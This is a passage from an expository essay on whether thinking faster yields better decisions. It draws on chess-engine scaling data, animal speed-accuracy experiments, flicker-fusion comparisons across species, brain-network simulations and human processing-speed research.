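Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, claims without giving data that doubling a chess engine's speed once added about 70 Elo points but now adds almost nothing for the top engines. In *Doubling of time control*, an older thread on the same forum, another contributor extrapolated to a level of play at which every game between two copies of Komodo would be a draw and doubling the time would gain nothing.

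Two engines can draw a game even when one plays better moves. If the starting position is a draw with good play, and both engines play well enough to hold it, one can become much better without winning more often. Even then, its rating advantage will shrink towards zero. Testers therefore often start games from unbalanced openings, in which one side already has an advantage, and play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game.

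Stockfish's developers ran matches of over 70,000 games each between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17, giving the older engine equal time, four times as much or eight times as much. The table shows how much each doubling of Stockfish 14's time improved its results on average. The last column uses the developers' alternative measure, which is based on how many pairs of games each engine wins and ignores tied pairs.

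| Newer engine's time per game | Openings | Rating points per doubling | Each doubling multiplied the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 61 | 4.7 |
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 41 | 4.4 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 39 | 3.7 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 21 | 3.3 |

From the top row to the bottom, the gain in rating points falls by about two-thirds, but the gain in the last column falls by less than a third. Draws account for most of the apparent loss of benefit. In the longer games with balanced openings and eight times as much time, 92% of the pairs ended level. So Blass is roughly right about where ratings are heading, at least in long games from balanced openings, but this doesn't mean that a faster engine has stopped finding better moves.

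If only the result matters, though, a move from one drawn position to another has no regret, no matter how a stronger engine rates it.

Draws also reduce the measured benefit of better software. Computer Chess Index (2026) uses three time limits. Between version 12 in 2020 and version 18 in January 2026, Stockfish gained 227 points at the fastest limit, but only 139 and 135 at the two slower ones.

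Self-play, by contrast, inflates rating gains. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares two estimates of the progress from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13. The developers' own tests, which match versions of Stockfish against each other, give 631 points, while a rating list with many different engines gives 379. This is probably because two versions of one engine share most of their weaknesses, so the one that searches deeper finds nearly everything its opponent finds and a bit more. The 14 to 335 points in the Stockfish 8 experiment come only from self-play and may be too high for the same reason.

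Ratings from different lists can't be subtracted from each other. Stockfish 17.1 is rated almost 3800 on one list of fast games and about 3600 on a list of slower ones, but it doesn't play better with less time. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, explains that the two lists rate separate pools of players and that fast games magnify the differences between engines.

### Speed against software

Measuring the time an old engine needs to match a new one avoids some of these problems, because the result is a speed-up rather than a number of points. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times faster at running the engine. On this measure, software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.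 The post reaches a similar split by counting rating points, with hardware responsible for 30% to 50% of the progress. All of its games were 30 seconds or less.

In the same post, Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a recent Stockfish even though both ran on a modern computer, so the gap between them was too wide to measure. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8 running on a 1997 home computer could have matched Garry Kasparov, then world champion. Home computers running the programs of their own time didn't reach that level until about 2006. The estimate could easily be off by a few years, since it involves running a modern program on hardware it wasn't made for and comparing computers' ratings with people's.

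The developers' matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 suggest that the advantage of better software grows with thinking time. When the newer engine had ten seconds per game, the older one needed about six times as long to match it. When the newer engine had a minute, the developers estimate that the older one needed about 16 times as long. They had to extrapolate that second figure because the older engine was still behind with eight times as long, the most they gave it. Two time limits are too few to show whether the factor keeps growing, but if it does, no fixed speed-up would make Stockfish 14 as good as Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 14 would fail Russell and Subramanian's test.

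A slower chess program sometimes plays better. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network for judging positions, which took more work per position. The last version without the network examined 2.3 million positions per second on one model of processor, and a version from 2023 examined 1.3 million on the same model, though in a different speed test. Stockfish 12 was still rated 90 to 168 points above its predecessor, depending on the time limit, according to Computer Chess Index.

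Better pruning can also increase the depth gained from a speed-up. To reach a search depth of 49 from the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17. Examining a thousand times as many positions took Stockfish 10 from depth 29 to 49 and Stockfish 17 from about 19 to 49, so a thousandfold speed-up would add about 20 levels for the older version and 30 for the newer one. Both versions skip most lines long before depth 49, and a level in one may not be worth as much as a level in the other. But both gain far more depth from such a speed-up than the two moves a brute-force search would gain.

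## Do animals decide worse when they decide faster?

Biologists can't halve an animal's thinking time without changing anything else, as an experimenter can with a chess engine. They instead change the consequences of mistakes and delays, then record how long the animal takes and how well it chooses. Animals usually make more mistakes when they hurry a hard choice, but hurrying an easy one does little harm. However, these experiments mostly test when an animal stops gathering information, whereas speeding up its mind would change how much it could take in before stopping.

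### Bees and similar colours

In an experiment published in 2003, Lars Chittka, Adrian Dyer and their colleagues let bumblebees forage in a "virtual flower meadow" where only flowers of one colour gave a reward. When the researchers put bitter quinine in the wrong flowers, the bees slowed down and chose more accurately, according to Fresh Science's *What can bees teach us about speed shopping?*, a summary that quotes Dyer.

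*Speed–accuracy tradeoffs in animal decision making*, a review by Chittka, Skorupski and Raine (2009), reports that bees gain from extra time when colours are similar but not when they are clearly different. A bee that already gets nearly every choice right has few errors left to remove. Similarly, *Aversive Reinforcement Improves Visual Discrimination Learning in Free-Flying Honeybees* reports that quinine improved honeybees' choices only between similar colours. However, that study has no decision times to show whether the honeybees slowed down.

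Punishment may also work by making bees pay closer attention. *Long Term Effects of Aversive Reinforcement on Colour Discrimination Learning* found that bumblebees spent equally long inspecting flowers whether the wrong ones held water or quinine, but bees that encountered quinine early performed better throughout the experiment. So the 2003 result shows that bees can choose more accurately when errors are punished more, but the extra time may not explain all of the improvement.

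Bees can be both slower and less accurate on a harder task, as chess players can in a harder position. *Visual Search and Decision Making in Bees* (Skorupski, Spaethe and Chittka, 2006) describes honeybees looking for a disc of one colour among discs of other colours. When the number of wrong discs rose from one to 15, the bees took about 1.5 times as long and made four times as many errors.

According to the same review, a bee needs about 10 milliseconds to work out an object's colour, so it can miss a flower that passes through its view too quickly. Bumblebees searching for small flowers fly lower and more slowly. When the flowers are so small that colour vision would still be too slow, the bees switch to a less precise visual channel that takes about half as long. A bee that processed colour twice as fast could in principle fly over the same meadow twice as fast, or use its more reliable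 colour vision on smaller flowers.

### Ants choosing a nest

Rock ants live in crevices that crumble, so they often have to move. A scout that finds a promising site leads other ants to it, and they may recruit more. Once the number of ants inside reaches a *quorum*, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony over.

Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, compared ant colonies choosing a new nest in harsh and benign conditions. In harsh conditions, the colonies chose sooner and were less discriminating. They had found all the available nests before they began to move, so their mistakes came from gathering too few opinions about those nests, not from missing a better one.

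An ant colony controls how quickly it chooses a new nest by changing its quorum, the number of ants that must find a site acceptable before the colony moves. A low quorum lets the colony leave a destroyed nest quickly, but a few ants' mistakes can then decide the outcome. Colonies use a higher quorum when the old nest is intact and they can take longer to choose. Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues compare this process to groups of neurons gathering evidence up to a threshold, as in the drift-diffusion model, in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*. But ants also have to walk between the nests, so faster brains alone would presumably save the colony little time.

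Rock ants can correct a hurried mistake. They keep surveying after they have settled and move again if they find a sufficiently better nest, according to *Anna R Dornhaus*, the BIO5 research institute's page on one of the experimenters. For an exposed colony, taking a mediocre nest now and a good one later may well be better than waiting. The usual measure of accuracy counts the first choice as an error, even if the colony stays there only briefly.

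### Why rats and mice seemed to disagree

Rodents can tell smells apart within 200 milliseconds, and recordings from their brains suggest that much of the information is there after 50. Researchers have disagreed about whether a longer sniff helps. Chittka and colleagues cite Uchida and Mainen's 2003 study of rats as evidence that animals don't always have to trade accuracy for speed. But Abraham and colleagues reported in 2004 that mice stayed accurate on similar smells by taking longer.

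The rules of the task may explain much of this. If an animal is rewarded for choosing the right one of two options, it earns a reward half the time by guessing, so it may settle for a short sniff even when a longer one would make it more accurate. Its sniffing time would then reflect the accuracy it finds good enough, which may be well below the best it could achieve.

In 2006, Rinberg and colleagues trained mice to keep sniffing until a buzzer signalled that a reward was available, and varied how long that took. Accuracy depended on both how hard the smells were to tell apart and how much time the mice were given. Mice that could set their own pace sniffed only briefly and were less accurate.

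Extra time also helps more when a smell is weak. Chittka and colleagues describe a study in which honeybees identified the strongest smells accurately after 200 milliseconds, while their accuracy with the weakest was still improving after a second. An experiment with only strong, distinct smells could therefore miss a trade-off that would appear with weaker ones. Chittka and colleagues suggest testing the guessing explanation by changing the rewards and seeing whether the animals sniff for longer.

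### When the careless bee collects more

Skorupski and colleagues point out that avoiding errors benefits a bee only if it raises the reward rate, the amount of nectar and pollen the bee collects per unit of time. Suppose two bees each spend five seconds flying to a flower and feeding. The quick bee takes one second to choose and is right 80% of the time, while the careful bee takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time.

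| Situation | Quick bee: rewards per minute | Careful bee: rewards per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing extra | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Each error wastes ten more seconds | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Errors cost nothing extra, both choose twice as fast | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Errors cost nothing extra, both choose ten times as fast | 9.4 | 10.8 |

The quick bee collects more than the careful bee unless each error wastes more than about five extra seconds. Faster thinking also favours the careful bee, because she spends more of her time choosing and so saves more of it. A quick and careless style can therefore be better for a slow-thinking bee but not for a fast-thinking one in the same meadow.

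James Burns argued in 2005 that impulsive bees can forage better because checking flowers carefully can take more time than mistakes waste. Chittka and colleagues use this idea to explain why bees distinguish flower colours more than ten times as finely in the laboratory as in the field. It might also explain why bees visit some orchids that offer no nectar and only roughly resemble flowers that do. A bee could lose more time by checking every flower thoroughly than by visiting the occasional orchid. Chittka and colleagues say that this still needs testing.

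Burns and Dyer argued in 2008 that a colony can benefit from having both quick and careful bees. In the table, quick bees do better when errors matter little and careful bees do better when errors matter a lot, and a colony is likely to meet both conditions. The colony wouldn't need a mix if every bee could adjust perfectly, but bees adjust only partly. Those that were quick before the researchers changed the contents of the wrong flowers were still quick afterwards. To get the full benefit, the colony would also need its bees to end up foraging where their style works best. Chittka and colleagues list whether this happens as a question for future experiments.

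### Hasty and careful fish

Guppies differ in the same way, and by much more. In one experiment, wild male guppies started in the middle of a three-chamber maze and had to remember which side chamber led to females. The most careful fish were about twice as accurate as the hastiest but "two log units slower", which on the usual base-10 scale means about a hundred times slower. Males from streams with many predators took longer to choose than males from safer streams.

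The careful fish also had a relatively larger telencephalon, the part of the brain that fish use for spatial memory. Chittka and colleagues suggest that fish with poor memories may choose quickly because exploring at random finds a reward sooner than trying to remember. If so, poor memory causes both the haste and the errors, and the hasty fish would have gained little by slowing down.

Fast learning is also different from fast choosing. Raine and Chittka (2012), in *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, trained bumblebees to expect food from yellow flowers and then switched the reward to blue ones. Bees that learned quickly were no worse at changing what they had learned.

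### Paying for more information per second

Accuracy can also fall when decision time hardly changes. In *Bumblebees Express Consistent, but Flexible, Speed-Accuracy Tactics Under Different Levels of Predation*, bumblebees chose between similar colours under threat from spiders. When the spiders were hard to see, the bees became less accurate but took about as long as before. Looking out for spiders may have left them with less attention for the flowers.

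de Froment, Rubenstein and Levin (2014), in *An Extra Dimension to Decision-Making in Animals*, argue that the usual trade-off omits *effort per unit of time*. By this they mean whatever an animal spends to get more information out of each second, such as attention, or energy for moving faster between patches of food. An animal that can increase its effort doesn't have to give up as much accuracy when it has to hurry.

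In one model, an animal under a fruit tree examines fallen husks to decide whether the tree is worth climbing. 80% of the husks are sound under a good tree and 20% under a bad one. The animal judges a husk correctly three times out of four with a glance and every time with a careful look, but a careful look uses two units of energy. A correct decision gains it 50 units. The animal stops examining husks when one kind outnumbers the other by whatever margin gives the highest net gain.

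| Time cost per husk | Animal | Husks examined, on average | Correct decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Either (glancing is best) | 22.7 | 98.7% | 47.1 |
| 1 | Can only glance | 7.3 | 86.5% | 35.9 |
| 1 | Can look carefully | 2.9 | 94.1% | 38.2 |

If a predator appears and makes each moment of delay ten times as harmful, an animal that can look carefully and one that can't should both decide sooner. But the one that can look carefully decides in less than half the time the other takes and is right more often. De Froment and colleagues get the same result in their own simulations.

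This is the nearest that animals come to a speed-up, but it takes extra energy. If the glancing animal could do everything ten times faster without using more energy, the time per husk would drop from 1 back to 0.1. It would examine 22.7 husks in the time that 2.3 used to take, and be right 98.7% of the time. It would then be both faster and more accurate than the careful animal.

Effort can't remove all the uncertainty, since some husks under a good tree really are rotten. De Froment and colleagues expect animals to evolve adjustable effort only if enough of the noise comes from their own senses and each extra bit of effort brings a smaller benefit than the last. They also think the harm from taking longer must vary enough to justify keeping the ability, and must not always rise and fall with the harm from making more effort.

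The model is better developed than the evidence for it. De Froment and colleagues predict that bumblebees foraging in dim light will use more energy to warm themselves when predators are about, because warmth speeds up light-sensing cells in other insects. They also predict that ant colonies will send out more scouts when delay is dangerous. Both predictions would be fairly easy to test. If the second is correct, it would show that a colony can decide faster by using more scouts, without any ant having to think faster.

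### Great tits feeding their chicks

Most of these results come from artificial flowers, mazes and laboratory nests. For *Decision-making in the wild* (2025), Caro, Villareal and colleagues filmed 62 wild great tits in the Netherlands as they decided which chick to feed. For the first week after hatching, half the broods received extra food, worth about a fifth of their daily needs. At least one chick starved in 41% of these broods, compared with 82% of the others.

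On the eighth day, the researchers swapped chicks between nests so that all the parents faced similar broods of six or seven unfamiliar chicks. They also hand-fed about half of the chicks first, so that some would beg harder than others. Any difference between the two groups of parents therefore had to come from the parents themselves. Over 1,508 visits, the parents took a median of two seconds and a mean of four seconds to decide.

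Parents that hadn't received extra food took longer to choose. Caro and colleagues call them the "high-urgency" group, but a higher risk of starvation also makes a wrong choice more serious. The parents responded much as bumblebees did to quinine, by taking more care when mistakes were more serious. The result isn't completely solid, because the effect of extra food differed between males and females in the 1,030 most typical visits, in which the parent fed one of the hungriest-looking chicks without changing its mind.

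The differences between individual parents also fit the laboratory findings, with some averaging under two seconds per choice and others more than ten. After moving food from one chick's mouth to another's, a parent took longer on its next visit, much as people slow down after a mistake.

Parents also took longer when they fed a chick they usually pass over, such as a small or distant one. If those choices were mistakes, the slower decisions were the worse ones, which would contradict the trade-off. But a parent may have good reason to feed a small chick, and Caro and colleagues stress that no single feed is correct or incorrect. The slow choices could also have taken longer because they were difficult. In addition, the recorded times include any moving of food between chicks, which happened in 29% of visits and raised the average from 2.7 to 8.1 seconds. The study supports the idea that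 animals take more care when more is at stake, but it can't show whether more time led to better choices.

Having more options didn't reliably slow the birds down either. In the typical visits, they took longer when fewer chicks were begging. Female túngara frogs came closer to the expected pattern in *Effects of information load on response times in frogs and bats* (Hemingway, Lea and colleagues, 2019). They took about 57 seconds to approach a loudspeaker playing a simple mating call, and about 97 seconds when two loudspeakers played the same call. Because the two calls were identical, the extra 40 seconds couldn't have led to a better choice.

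How quickly great tit parents make decisions might affect whether their chicks survive. Slower parents were more likely than faster ones to lose a chick over the next two weeks when neither had received extra food, but less likely when both had. This evidence is weak because it comes from 32 broods and the researchers measured decision speed on a single day.

Caro and colleagues calculate that three extra seconds per visit would reduce a brood's 248 daily feeds by about six. That looks too high, because they treat the visits as if one bird made them all in turn. The two parents forage at the same time, and each returns only about every three and a half minutes, so the loss would be nearer three or four feeds. By the same arithmetic, thinking twice as fast would save a parent about two seconds per trip, or roughly 1% of its time, because it spends most of each trip finding food.

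## Do species with faster senses and nerves decide better?

Species differ in how fast their eyes and nerves work, just as individual great tits differ in how long they take to choose. A pigeon can see flicker in a light that looks steady to a person. If fast processing were enough for good decisions, the animals with the fastest senses should be among the best problem-solvers.

### Three measures of speed

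A common measure is the *critical flicker fusion frequency*, the rate, in flashes per second (hertz, Hz), at which a flashing light starts to look steady. Researchers either train an animal to tell flickering lights from steady ones or record the electrical response of its retina. Retinal recordings show what the eye can pick up, which may be more than the animal notices.

Another measure is how fast signals travel along nerves, but a large animal can have fast nerves and still respond late because its signals have farther to travel. At 50 metres per second, a signal takes 2 milliseconds to cover 10 centimetres and 40 milliseconds to cover 2 metres. Reaction time includes everything from sensing to moving, so a heavy limb can lengthen it just as a slow decision can. Flicker rate avoids both problems, but it doesn't measure what happens after seeing.

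### Small bodies and fast eyes

In *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (2013), Healy, McNally and colleagues compared flicker rates in 34 vertebrate species. All the animals in this selection from their data are active in bright light.

| Animal | Flicker rate | Body mass | Brain mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 Hz | 0.2 kg | 3.6 g |
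| Pigeon | 100 Hz | 0.3 kg | 2.3 g |
| Rhesus macaque | 95 Hz | 7.7 kg | 92 g |
| Chicken | 87 Hz | 2.7 kg | 3.6 g |
| Dog | 80 Hz | 14 kg | 80 g |
| Human | 60 Hz | 67 kg | 1,300 g |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 354 kg | 30 g |

In their best model, a tenfold higher metabolic rate per gram is associated with a flicker rate about 13 Hz higher. The flicker rate falls by 2 Hz for every extra 10 kilograms of body mass, which amounts to 13 Hz for a human's weight. It is 41 Hz lower in species that live in dim light. The estimated effect of body mass probably depends heavily on three sea turtles, because they are the only bright-light species in the data that weigh more than a person.

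The model predicts about 66 Hz for humans, close to the measured 60 Hz, but its predictions can be far off. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* (2016) used a model based on that of Healy and colleagues to predict 95 Hz for the pied flycatcher, a small insect-eating bird whose measured rate is about 146 Hz.

Healy and colleagues attribute the pattern to what an animal can do with the information. Fast vision uses energy, and a large animal can't turn quickly enough to benefit from fine timing. But slow vision handicaps some hunters. One tiger beetle has to keep stopping during a chase to work out where its prey has gone. Swordfish have tissue that heats their eyes, which speeds up their vision.

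Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) describes a much larger study with similar results, covering 237 species, including insects and starfish. Flying animals had flicker rates about twice those of other animals, and predators that chase agile prey had higher rates than animals whose food moves slowly or not at all. In water, smaller and more manoeuvrable species tended to see faster than larger ones.

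The measurements vary in quality. *Temporal vision* (2021) reports that many studies don't properly document the light level and temperature, both of which affect the result. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (2022) gives a range from 0.57 Hz in a snail to between 300 and 500 Hz in a beetle, and treats these as reliable limits because nobody had challenged them for nearly 20 years. That's a weak reason to trust the beetle figure, since the researchers who measured it said it was inaccurate.

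### Flicker rate and the felt pace of time

A flicker test doesn't show that a pigeon experiences the world in slow motion, although Trinity College Dublin's announcement says that animals "experience time itself at dramatically different speeds". Dimming the lights lowers a person's flicker rate and makes a fly harder to follow, but the fly's buzzing doesn't rise in pitch and the rest of the world doesn't seem to speed up.

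Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*, an essay from an animal welfare research organisation, estimates a roughly 40% chance that flicker-fusion frequency approximately matches the subjective experience of time under ideal conditions. A brain that takes in fast-changing images may need to run its other processes faster too, including conscious ones, which would support the link. But quick reactions often happen without any conscious decision, as when a person pulls a hand off a hot stove before feeling the pain, so a fly could benefit from fast vision without experiencing more moments per second.

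Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman tested whether people see faster when time seems to slow down. They dropped 20 people 31 metres in a controlled free fall. The participants judged their own fall to have lasted 36% longer than other people's, but they got no better at reading digits that flashed too quickly to see. This suggests that the apparent slowing didn't come with faster vision. However, the participants knew they were safe, and the experiment was too small to rule out a modest improvement. Hagura and colleagues later found evidence of a link. People preparing to reach for something saw a flicker as slower and also detected more letters in a rapid sequence.

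The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his co-authors Ishan Singhal and Anil Seth propose comparing species by their "timescapes", because they think a single number can't capture how an animal experiences time, according to LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026). A timescape covers how an animal's brain combines inputs into one moment, how it revises that moment, how long attention stays on one thing, how long a perception lasts after its cause has gone, and how long it takes to switch to another. The Debrief's *Scientists Say 'Timescapes' Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time* reports that the same species can score very differently on different tasks of this kind. An animal could detect flicker very quickly but be slow to revise a mistaken first impression, which would matter more for most decisions.

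### Are the quick species the clever ones?

Flicker rates don't match any obvious ranking of intelligence. Rethink Priorities lists roughly similar values for hermit crabs (53 Hz), humans (60), locusts (65) and goldfish (67), but very different values for geckos (20) and iguanas (80). About a third of the species on its list have a higher rate than humans.

Researchers also need a measure of good decisions that works across species to find out whether fast animals decide well. MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, an animal learned that food was always in the same place, then watched someone move it, and failed if it went back to the old place. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible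 food and hit the wall.

Neither task is mainly a test of speed. An animal that bumps into the cylinder has failed to hold back a movement, and faster nerves alone might only make it do so sooner. Speed would help only if the signal to stop was already on its way but arriving too late.

Absolute brain volume predicted success best, better than brain size relative to body size. But *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* (2025) points out that the link with brain size was significant only among monkeys and apes, which were also the only animals to beat chance on the moved-food task. That comparison is weak outside the primates because it included only three bird species and one rodent.

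Other birds did much better on the cylinder task. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) found that the three species match great apes despite having far smaller brains, and *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports good results in a small songbird. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) casts doubt on absolute brain size as the best predictor of performance across distantly related animals. Small birds also tend to have fast vision, so these results would fit a link between speed and self-control, but they would fit several other explanations equally well.

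It's also unclear how well the tasks measure decision-making in general. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean and colleagues' results don't show how self-control evolved. Holding back a reach is a simpler ability than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

Birds such as crows have very densely packed neurons, so the number of neurons may explain the birds' success better than brain size does. Dense packing also shortens the distance signals travel, so speed could still be part of the explanation. Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke argued in 2005 that the number of neurons in the cortex, together with conduction speed, correlates with intelligence better than brain size does. By their estimate, humans had only slightly more cortical neurons than elephants and whales, so much of the difference in intelligence would have to come from conduction speed and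 the distance between neurons.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues later counted the neurons in an African elephant's brain and found only about a third as many in its cortex as in a human's. If that count is right, speed is much less necessary to explain the difference between humans and elephants. But neuron counts don't measure how the neurons connect, and two brains with the same number could still work very differently.

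Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* predicts that ranking species by measures of speed would give a radically different order from ranking them by brain size or neuron count. The limited vertebrate data are consistent with this. Among Healy and colleagues' 18 bright-light species with a recorded brain mass, the rank correlation between flicker rate and brain mass is about −0.3, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites and 0 means they are unrelated. Chance could easily produce −0.3 with so few species, so it is no evidence that animals with faster vision have bigger brains.

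Brain mass is only a rough measure of problem-solving ability. A direct test would need to measure speed and problem-solving in the same species and control for size, habitat, diet and ancestry. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show how speeding up an animal's brain affects its decisions. A ground squirrel differs from a tortoise in its senses, memory, diet and use of its paws, and any of these could affect how well it solves a problem. A weak correlation wouldn't show that speed is useless either, because a fast species might decide worse if its brain ran more slowly.

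### A chimpanzee network and a human one

Computer models allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can change one feature of a brain and keep the rest the same. Pang, Rilling and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics*, used this approach to compare the large-scale wiring of human and chimpanzee brains. They used MRI scans of 58 women and 22 female chimpanzees to map the connections between 114 matching regions of the cortex, then averaged the maps for each species.

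The two maps were similar overall. Humans had 23 connections that chimpanzees lacked, and chimpanzees had six that humans lacked. Routes between regions were also shorter on average in humans, with stronger connections counted as shorter distances.

The researchers simulated the activity of each region in human and chimpanzee brains. As they raised the network's excitability, some regions switched quickly from low to high activity and others changed gradually. The human regions behaved much more alike than the chimpanzee regions did, and the simulated human brain combined activity across regions more easily. The slowest human regions ran about twice as fast as the slowest chimpanzee regions.

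To see what this might mean for decisions, they built a second model in which every region was a small drift-diffusion process influenced by the regions connected to it. They ran it over many trials and averaged the accuracy of all the regions.

The chimpanzee network was more accurate before 0.36 seconds, but the human network was more accurate by the end of the simulation. The chimpanzee network did better early on because the regions that could switch activity quickly reached correct decisions before the rest. The human network seems to have depended more on combining information from many regions, which took longer but eventually gave better answers.

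Pang and colleagues then let each simulated region excite or inhibit itself. More excitation made decisions faster but less accurate overall, much like lowering a threshold. The human network needed extra excitation to match the chimpanzee network's early accuracy, so stronger inhibition in human brains could also contribute to the slow start.

In the model, speeding up two minds equally can change which one decides better. If both networks ran twice as fast, the human network would overtake the chimpanzee network after 0.18 seconds instead of 0.36. With a deadline of 0.25 seconds, the chimpanzee network would therefore decide better at normal speed, and the human network would decide better at double speed.

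The wiring in this comparison comes from chimpanzees and people, but the decisions and the 0.36 seconds come from the model. No chimpanzee or person performed the task. The model also counts every brain region equally, although a real decision may involve only some of them.

The researchers checked parts of the simulation against other data. Brain scans suggested that regions with more myelin, the insulation that helps nerves carry signals quickly, also switched activity quickly in the model. Scans of brain activity showed stronger links between regions in humans than in macaques, as the model would predict, but the researchers had no such scans for chimpanzees. These checks support the simulated brain activity more than the simulated decisions.

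### Chimpanzees and briefly shown numerals

Pang and colleagues suggest that their result could explain why chimpanzees match or outperform humans on some simple tasks of perception and movement, while humans do better on tasks that need longer processing. A well-known 2007 experiment by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa seems to fit this explanation. Numerals appeared briefly at scattered positions on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu did about as well when he saw the numerals for a fifth of a second as when he saw them for three times as long, whereas university students did much worse as the time got shorter.

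But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people could match his accuracy with practice. Practice presumably didn't make their nerves conduct faster, so the original gap may have had little to do with the speed of either species' brain. Even if young chimpanzees do take in a brief display better than people, the task tests memory much more than judgement, because it has one correct order and doesn't require weighing options.

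## Are mentally quick people better decision-makers?

People, like species, differ in how fast they think, and psychologists have far more data on people. For over a century, researchers have compared people's intelligence scores with their *processing speed*, which is how quickly they do simple tasks that almost anyone would get right with enough time. Quicker people tend to score higher, but it is much less clear that their quickness is the reason, or that it leads them to better decisions.

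Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite a meta-analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants, in which people with shorter reaction times tended to have higher general intelligence. They call these correlations strong, but those in their own data on 1,176 young adults are moderate. General intelligence correlated at 0.25 with a test of processing speed and at 0.43 with a card-sorting test that also requires mental flexibility.

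If speed and intelligence scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that the quicker of two randomly chosen people has the higher intelligence score about 58% of the time, and a correlation of 0.43 raises this to 64%. *Faster ≠ Smarter* (Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues, 2023) quotes a similar range from the manual of a commercial test battery, in which processing speed and quantitative reasoning correlate at 0.21 to 0.42, depending on age and subtest.

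### Does quick processing produce intelligence?

The psychologist Arthur Jensen thought that a faster mind decides better. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever accounts for this the *general factor* of intelligence. According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, a paper on speed tests, Jensen proposed that the speed of elementary mental steps, such as taking in information and retrieving it from memory, contributes to this factor. He also speculated that differences in speed reflect basic differences between people's nervous systems.

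Mental quickness could improve decisions by letting a person use a piece of information before she forgets it. Suppose someone is working out 17 × 6 + 23 × 4 in her head. She gets 102 for the first part and has to remember it while she works out the second. If the 102 fades after five seconds and the second multiplication takes her six, she loses it. Someone who multiplies twice as fast needs only three seconds and gets the answer. But this works only if she forgets at the ordinary pace. If her whole mind ran twice as fast, the 102 would fade after 2.5 seconds and she would lose it too, just as speeding up the leaky agents in the drift-diffusion model didn't make them more accurate.

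Other psychologists think reasoning depends mainly on how much a person can hold in working memory, as *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* explains. Speed and reasoning could also have a common cause. In research that Schirner and colleagues cite, reaction time is the second-best predictor of death, after smoking, and accounts for two-thirds of the relationship between intelligence and death. Quick reactions can't plausibly save that many lives directly, so reaction time is probably in part a sign of general health, which could affect intelligence scores in ways that don't depend on speed.

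A third possibility is that mental abilities strengthen one another as they develop. Speed and arithmetic could then be correlated because both are linked to some other ability. Tancoš and colleagues describe an analysis of a standard adult intelligence test in which arithmetic had a weak direct link to one speed subtest and a very small negative link to another.

### Quick on easy problems, slow on hard ones

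Schirner and colleagues gave people 24 pattern puzzles that got steadily harder and had no time limit. The people who solved more puzzles took longer over their correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number solved and the median time. If intelligent people simply had faster brains, they might have been expected to finish every puzzle sooner.

Much of that could be because the better solvers got further. The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so weaker solvers never saw some of the hardest puzzles. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people's times on each puzzle separately. People with higher scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles but more slowly on the other 16.

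Guessing may explain part of this reversal. Suppose a strong solver works on a hard puzzle for a minute and gets it right, while a weak one gives up after ten seconds and guesses correctly. Both answers count as correct, so the strong solver looks slower. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the weak solver would have done better by taking longer.

The result also doesn't show that the strong solvers had slow minds. As with Anna and her eight inspection reports, a person can process information quickly and still take a long time to decide. In this study, scores on the two speed tests barely correlated with the median time people took on the puzzles they solved (0.03 and −0.04). In some cases of the drift-diffusion model, a faster agent should even take longer. So the result is a good reason not to judge people's reasoning by how quickly they answer, but it doesn't refute Jensen.

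### A simulated brain for each participant

To look for a mechanism, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of the brains of 650 participants. Each model had 379 regions, connected according to scans of that person's wiring. The researchers adjusted how strongly the regions excited and inhibited one another until the simulated activity closely matched the person's brain scans. They then connected each model to a small decision circuit in which two groups of neurons, one for each option, compete until one wins.

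When the circuit received weaker input, it gathered evidence for longer and made fewer mistakes. More closely synchronised input to one part of the circuit also made it more accurate. With strong, poorly synchronised input, it decided before gathering enough evidence. The models of people with higher reasoning scores chose more accurately and more slowly, as those people had on the hard puzzles. This looks more like a difference in threshold than in processing speed.

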